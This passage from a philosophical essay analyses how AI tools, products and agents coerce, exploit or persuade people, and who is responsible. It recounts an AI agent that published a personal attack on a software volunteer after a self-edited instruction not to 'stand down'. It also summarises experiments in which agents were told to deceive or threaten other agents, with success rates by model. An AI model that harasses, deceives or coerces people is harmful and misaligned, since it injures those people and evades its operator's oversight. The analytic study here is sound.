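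The second version changes if an AI agent replaces the father. If software sets the wage and software can't be an exploiter, then either the son is the exploiter or nobody exploits the woman. It seems more reasonable to call the son the exploiter, at least if he knows or should know how the software is likely to save him money. Malmqvist and Szigeti similarly say that when someone acts as a mere proxy, for example because they are following orders or don't know what they are part of, the exploiter is the person behind the proxy.

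### Tool, product and agent

The table applies these points to the three roles that AI can have. The entries for agents are the most debatable.

| Role | Coercion | Exploitation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Influencer: the person who sends the threat. Responsible: that person. | Influencer: the person who makes the unfair offer. Responsible: that person. | Influencer: the person who uses the message. Responsible: that person. |
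| Product | Influencer: the firm that controls the penalty. Responsible: the firm. | Influencer: the firm that takes the unfair gain. Responsible: the firm, if it knows or should know. | Influencer: the firm if it wants the effect, otherwise the system. Responsible: the firm. |
| Agent | Influencer: the system, if it acts as if it had the aim. Responsible: the operator for poor supervision and the developer for poor safeguards. | Influencer: the operator, if he knows or should know; otherwise, at most, the system. Responsible: the operator, who should also give up the unfair gain. | Influencer: the system. Responsible: the operator and the developer, as with coercion. |

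Developers can share the blame even when AI is only a tool. Malmqvist and Szigeti mention a gun shop employee who sells a gun to a man, knowing pretty well that the man plans to kill someone. The employee doesn't share the killer's aim, but he is still to blame for helping. A developer that knew a customer was using its model for extortion, and kept serving them, would be to blame in much the same way.

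### "You respond, dont ask me"

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is a hard case because he seems to have wanted very little. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often, so that he could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it told him about comments on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says that after it reported the negative reaction to its attack on Shambaugh, he told it only to "act more professional".

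Whether or not the attack was coercion, the operator wasn't the one trying to influence Shambaugh if his story is true. The agent seems to have acted as if it had an aim, since it put a link to its post where Shambaugh would see it.

The operator resembles the son who didn't care how his father saved money, but the son had more warning. He knew his father could find the money only by cutting household costs, whereas few people would expect a program that fixes bugs to attack a volunteer's character. Still, the operator's ignorance was partly his own choice, because the agent kept bringing him comments and he kept sending it away. He is also responsible for leaving it running for six days after the attack, when he could no longer say he didn't know what it might do.

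How much the operator could have foreseen depends on who wrote the file that described the agent's personality. The file included an instruction not to let humans "bully or intimidate" the agent, and an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator says he doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the file and the agent changed or added the rest. The operator should have expected trouble if he wrote such instructions himself, and if the agent wrote them, his mistake was to let it rewrite its own instructions without checking the result.

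Suppose the agent had instead told Shambaugh that it would publish the post unless he accepted its code. He would have faced a real threat, but no human would have intended to threaten him. Calling the agent the coercer would then be useful, because otherwise we would have to say that nobody tried to coerce him. The operator would still be the obvious person to hold responsible, for much the same reasons as in the real case.

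The developers' responsibility is harder to assess. The operator said he switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. A company that saw only a few ordinary requests could hardly have prevented the attack, and the operator was responsible for limiting what it saw.

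## Acts that fit more than one form

Even when it is clear who influenced someone, it can be hard to say which form of influence they used. El-Sayed and colleagues' example of exploitation is an AI that takes advantage of people's poor command of a language to manipulate them. Suppose a landlord's chatbot tells a tenant who reads little English to sign a new lease at $1,900 a month. Her current lease, at a fair rent of $1,500, has a year left, but the chatbot mentions this only in legal jargon that she can't follow, so she signs. The chatbot has manipulated her, and the landlord has exploited her poor English.

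Coercion can overlap with exploitation too. Suppose a bakery takes all its orders through one company's software. The week before Christmas, when the bakery has no time to switch, the company's AI agent threatens to cut it off unless it pays triple the agreed fee. The contract runs until March, so cutting off the bakery would break the contract. The owner can't afford to lose her Christmas orders, so she pays. The company coerced her, and it also took unfair advantage of the season.

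El-Sayed and colleagues draw their three forms as separate boxes, though they never claim that the forms exclude one another. Their study covers manipulation but not exploitation, so the tenant's case would be both inside and outside the study.

### How someone agreed, and what they agreed to

One explanation for the overlap is that exploitation is a different kind of category from coercion and persuasion. Coercion and persuasion describe how one person got another to agree, either with a threat or by working on what the other believes or feels. Exploitation describes what was unfair about the result. On this view, the three-way division mixes two criteria, so the same act can be exploitation and also coercion or persuasion.

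*Exploitation: A primer* (Vrousalis, 2018) says that feudal lords exploited serfs by direct coercion. Capitalists may not force anyone to work for them, so if they exploit workers, as Marxists believe, they may do it without direct coercion. Coercion can also occur without exploitation. Vrousalis points out that a robber who takes a purse at gunpoint doesn't exploit the victim just by robbing her.

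People who protect children and vulnerable adults use the words similarly. Safeguarding Warwickshire, an English protection service, publishes a regional definition in which an exploiter takes advantage of an imbalance of power to "coerce, control, manipulate or deceive" someone. In this definition, coercion and manipulation are methods of exploitation rather than alternatives to it.

Exploitation may not require the exploiter to do anything to get what he wants. In one of Vrousalis's examples, Charlotte is in love with Werther and gives him everything she has in order to impress him. He is flattered, keeps the gifts and gives nothing back. Vrousalis thinks Werther exploits her, though he never asked for the gifts and she gave them freely. Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also held that people can exploit someone whose consent is fully voluntary. If they are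 right, exploitation can't simply be a way of getting people to agree.

One could reply that using someone's need is itself a way to influence them. The man who sold water to the lost hiker got $1,000 because she was thirsty and he had the only bottle. He didn't threaten her or change her mind about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes one version of exploitation as using someone's vulnerable circumstances to get them to go along with something unfair. That description includes a method, using the person's vulnerability, as well as an unfair result. If we took exploitation off the list, we would have no word for what the water seller did.

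The reply is right that the list needs such a word, but "exploitation" isn't the best one. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, used to illustrate an argument of Arneson's, a man sells sandwiches to a hungry customer. She pays only because she is hungry, so he uses her need to influence her, just as the water seller does. But if the price is fair, he doesn't seem to do anything wrong. Both men influence their customers by making an offer to someone in need, but only the water seller's offer is exploitative, because of the price he charges.

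Vrousalis would disagree, because he thinks an offer at a fair price can still be exploitative if it leaves the other person at the seller's mercy. He does think exploiters influence people in a particular way, by getting them to act because of the exploiter's power over them. But coercers do that too, so his view wouldn't separate the three forms either.

Wood distinguishes the weakness an exploiter plays on from what the exploiter gets to use, which helps explain why both sides have a point. What the exploiter gets to use is part of the result, while playing on a weakness is a method that may also be a form of manipulation or coercion, as when a blackmailer plays on his victim's fear of exposure.

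A deal can be unfair in its terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls substantive unfairness, or in how people reached it, which it calls procedural unfairness. The tenant suffered both, since the rent was too high and she couldn't understand the lease. But if the chatbot had used the same jargon to get her to renew at $1,500, on terms no worse than before, it would have manipulated her without giving the landlord an unfair gain. Even philosophers with procedural accounts of exploitation, such as Wertheimer and Steiner, compare what someone got with what they would have got under fairer conditions. So how people reached a deal can help to show that its terms are unfair, but the terms still matter to whether the deal is exploitative.

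AI researchers often ignore these distinctions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats exploiting vulnerabilities as one feature of manipulation, along with hiding the influence and tailoring it to a particular person. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes threats in its list of 42 persuasion strategies. It also divides a strategy called "Exploiting Weakness" into three, including "Belief Coercion", which makes coercion a kind of exploitation and exploitation a kind of persuasion. But "Belief Coercion" means telling people outright what to believe or decide, without a threat, which is closer to bossiness than to coercion.

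### Two assistants arrange a meeting

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to study the forms separately despite this overlap. They instructed AI agents to use one particular means (persuasion, deception or coercion) on another AI agent, but didn't test exploitation.

They counted influence as persuasion only if it worked through arguments or framing, without lies or threats. Deception meant supplying false information, and coercion meant threatening or imposing penalties. An AI agent may not feel harm, so the penalties were things it had reason to avoid, such as failing at its task.

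In one test, two AI assistants arranged a one-hour meeting for two team leads in the same organisation. Each assistant could see only its own team lead's calendar. In all 50 pairs of calendars, each lead's favourite time clashed with something in the other's calendar, but there was a compromise time when both were free. In one pair, the first lead wanted 11:00, when the second had to prepare for an audit, and the second wanted 13:00, when the first had to decide whether to launch a campaign. Both were free at 9:00.

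In ordinary negotiations, the assistants nearly always found the compromise. The researchers then told the first assistant to win its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. To coerce, it could put a bad review on the other team lead's professional record, or report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended.

| Instructions to the first assistant | Won its preferred slot | Settled on an acceptable slot | No deal |
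|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate normally | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |

Assistants that used persuasion got their preferred slot much more often than those that negotiated normally, but they didn't score higher on average because so many of their negotiations failed. Smith and colleagues gave the first assistant 1 point for its preferred slot, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a costly slot or no meeting. Persuasion and normal negotiation both averaged 0.51, while deception averaged 0.78.

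The coercion figures aren't comparable with the others. The researchers mistakenly stopped the coercion negotiations after eight messages instead of twelve, and every failure to agree came at that limit, so some might have ended in a deal if they had continued. The coercing assistant was also instructed not to concede, suggest other times or argue about the merits, so it was almost certain to end up with either its preferred slot or no deal.

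Stubbornness probably explains some of the wins. In all three conditions, the first assistant had instructions to hold out for its preferred slot, which it didn't have in ordinary negotiations. An accommodating assistant might give in to someone who won't budge, even without any argument, lie or threat. Smith and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the first assistant only held out, so we can't tell how much the persuasion, deception or coercion added.

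Two Claude models threatened the other agent in only 21 of the 4,461 runs across the study in which they were instructed to coerce it, and all 21 were in the scheduling test. When assistants used coercive tactics to get a slot, they got worse results on average than in ordinary negotiations. This doesn't prove that the tactics backfired, because the assistants may have used them mostly after the other side had refused.

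The result also depended heavily on which model was the target. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave up the preferred slot in 47% and 62% of the persuasion runs, respectively, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 1%. Sonnet offered a compromise in 94% of these runs, but the persuader usually refused, and 62% ended without a meeting. Sonnet also resisted coercion fairly well, giving in 13% of the time, but it gave up the slot in 53% of the deception runs.

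In separate tests on AI reviewers, telling agents to persuade, deceive or coerce each raised approval rates on average, and telling them to deceive raised rates the most. Smith and colleagues warn that the agents often mixed these methods, so the results show the effect of each instruction rather than the effect of the method alone.

Although the researchers didn't test exploitation, their scheduling test measures something close to it. They varied how the first assistant tried to get its way and recorded whether it left the other side worse off when a time that suited both was available. To test exploitation, they would also need to give one side a weakness. Suppose the second team lead will lose a client unless the meeting happens today, and the first assistant finds out. If it then insists on a time it would otherwise have given up, it is taking advantage of her need. Researchers could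 test for this without telling the assistant to exploit anyone, by comparing what it demands with and without this information.

### What the three forms leave out

Like refusing to budge, fair payment is missing from the list, and it is probably the most common omission. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson imagines that he owns a first edition of *On Liberty* that someone else desperately wants. He can ask quite a high price without coercing the buyer, who will be no worse off than before if he turns the offer down. If the price is also fair for a rare book, Anderson isn't exploiting the buyer either. But the offer still influences the buyer, because it leads him to hand over his money.

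Persuaders draw attention to reasons that already exist, or seem to, while people who make offers and threats create new ones. By this standard, the offer isn't rational persuasion, even though it gives the buyer a relevant fact, that he can have the book if he pays. A threat such as "I will shoot you if you don't pay" also gives a relevant fact. Payment therefore needs its own place on the list. This matters for AI agents that have money to spend, because the easiest way for an agent to get someone to do something may be to pay them.

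Dependence is harder to classify. The philosopher Robert Goodin, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for it: the relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, they rely on one particular party for it, and that party can choose whether to supply it. The bakery's relationship with the company met all four, at least in practice, long before the company raised its price. The bakery's owner may have stopped complaining about faults in the software months earlier, for fear of losing it. If so, the company influenced her without threatening her or making an offer, and perhaps without knowing.

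People could depend on a chatbot in a similar way. Someone who confides only in a companion app may avoid criticising it for fear that it will treat her differently. Dependence is a position that someone is in, so it needn't be listed as a way to influence people. It helps to explain why threats and unfair offers work, but anyone who looks only for threats, offers and arguments will miss what people do to please someone they depend on.

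A third omission is control over which options a person sees. Carroll and colleagues use Wood's definition of coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. They suggest that a search engine could have coercive power over people who rely on it for their options if it hides some results for its own purposes.

Suppose a woman's pipe bursts on a Sunday night and she asks an AI assistant for a plumber. Nine are available, and seven charge about $200. The assistant shows her only the other two, who charge $400 each and pay its developer a commission. She calls one of them.

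"Coercion" seems the wrong word for this. The woman could escape the assistant's influence if a neighbour told her about the other seven plumbers, whereas a robbery victim who learns all the facts still has a gun pointing at her. Elsewhere in their paper, Carroll and colleagues say that people who know about an influence but don't accept it are being coerced rather than manipulated. By that test, the woman isn't being coerced, because she doesn't know that the assistant has hidden anything. Coercion would be a better description if the developer had also stopped the other seven from taking jobs that night, because then the cheaper options would be gone.

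The better label depends on the assistant's wording. If it says "These plumbers are available tonight", it deceives her by implying that there are no others. If it says "Here are two suggestions", she can guess that there are more, and the assistant has only made two of them easier to choose. Akbulut and colleagues would probably call this nudging. They define nudging as changing how choices are presented, and they distinguish it from coercion and manipulation. With either wording, the developer may also be exploiting her, because she needs help quickly and pays twice the usual price.

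If she had told the assistant to book a plumber itself, it wouldn't have influenced her choice, because she wouldn't have made one. It would have chosen badly on her behalf. As people let AI agents decide more things for them, some of the harm that now comes from influence may come from agents' bad choices instead.

### Three repairs

There are at least three ways to deal with these problems. The first is to keep the three forms but let an act belong to more than one. The second is to describe each act twice, first by the means and then by whether the terms were fair. The third is to stop sorting influence into forms and rank it by how much control it gives one person over another, as some older classifications do. The table shows each approach applied to the tenant and the bakery.

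| Repair | The tenant's lease | The bakery's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three forms | Persuasion (by manipulation) and exploitation | Coercion and exploitation |
| Cross means with terms | Manipulation, on unfair terms | A threat, on unfair terms |
| Use a scale of control | Somewhere in the middle | Near the controlling end |

The first repair is the easiest because people already know the words. It works well enough as a checklist, for example for testing whether a chatbot misbehaves. But it still leaves out some means of influence, such as payment, and it makes some similar cases look more different than they are.

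Suppose the bakery's contract had run out the day before the company tripled its price. The company would then be making a very unfair offer rather than threatening to break an agreement, unless it had some other duty to keep the bakery going. With the three forms, the label changes from "coercion and exploitation" to "exploitation" alone, which leaves out that an offer replaced the threat. Classifying the means and the terms separately seems more accurate, because it shows that the means changed from a threat to an offer while the terms stayed just as unfair.

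The second repair also helps identify a remedy. A translator would have protected the tenant from the jargon, and a limit on rent increases would have protected her from the price. For the bakery, a court that enforces contracts quickly would deal with the threat, but not if the contract had expired. The owner would then need another supplier or a rule against charging that price.

The main difficulty with the second repair is that it requires knowing which terms are fair, and philosophers disagree about that. It also doesn't apply to every case. If a chatbot convinces someone that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals, they haven't made a bargain, so there are no terms to judge. We can still ask whether the belief harms the person or benefits someone else, but that is a different question from whether terms are fair.

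A scale of control avoids the problem of fairness and suits questions about consent. If a patient's daughter has put so much pressure on him that he can't really refuse an operation, the doctor needs to know that before operating, whatever we call the pressure. But the scale doesn't distinguish fair offers from unfair ones. The lost hiker would find it even harder to turn down water at $3 than at $1,000, so the fair seller would have at least as much control over her as the exploiter. Similarly, the owner is under the same pressure whether the company threatens to break her contract or offers a new one after it expires. A scale that measures only pressure would treat the two cases alike, though she could sue over the first.

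Placing an act on the scale can also be hard. The bakery case fits easily on Feinberg's range in *Coercion, compulsion, force*, because the threat made refusing unreasonable, but the tenant's case fits badly. Nobody forced her to do anything, yet she had little chance of resisting a trick she couldn't understand. Success rates wouldn't determine where an act belongs either. In the scheduling test, deception won the preferred slot more often than coercion did, but the two were tested under different rules, and an agent that often falls for lies may still be able to check what it is told.

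For research on AI, the second repair seems the most useful. An experimenter can tell an agent which means to use, or record which one it chooses, and then separately examine the terms it gets. The results would show whether an agent that never threatens or deceives anyone still makes unfair bargains with desperate people, which a test for only threats and lies would miss.
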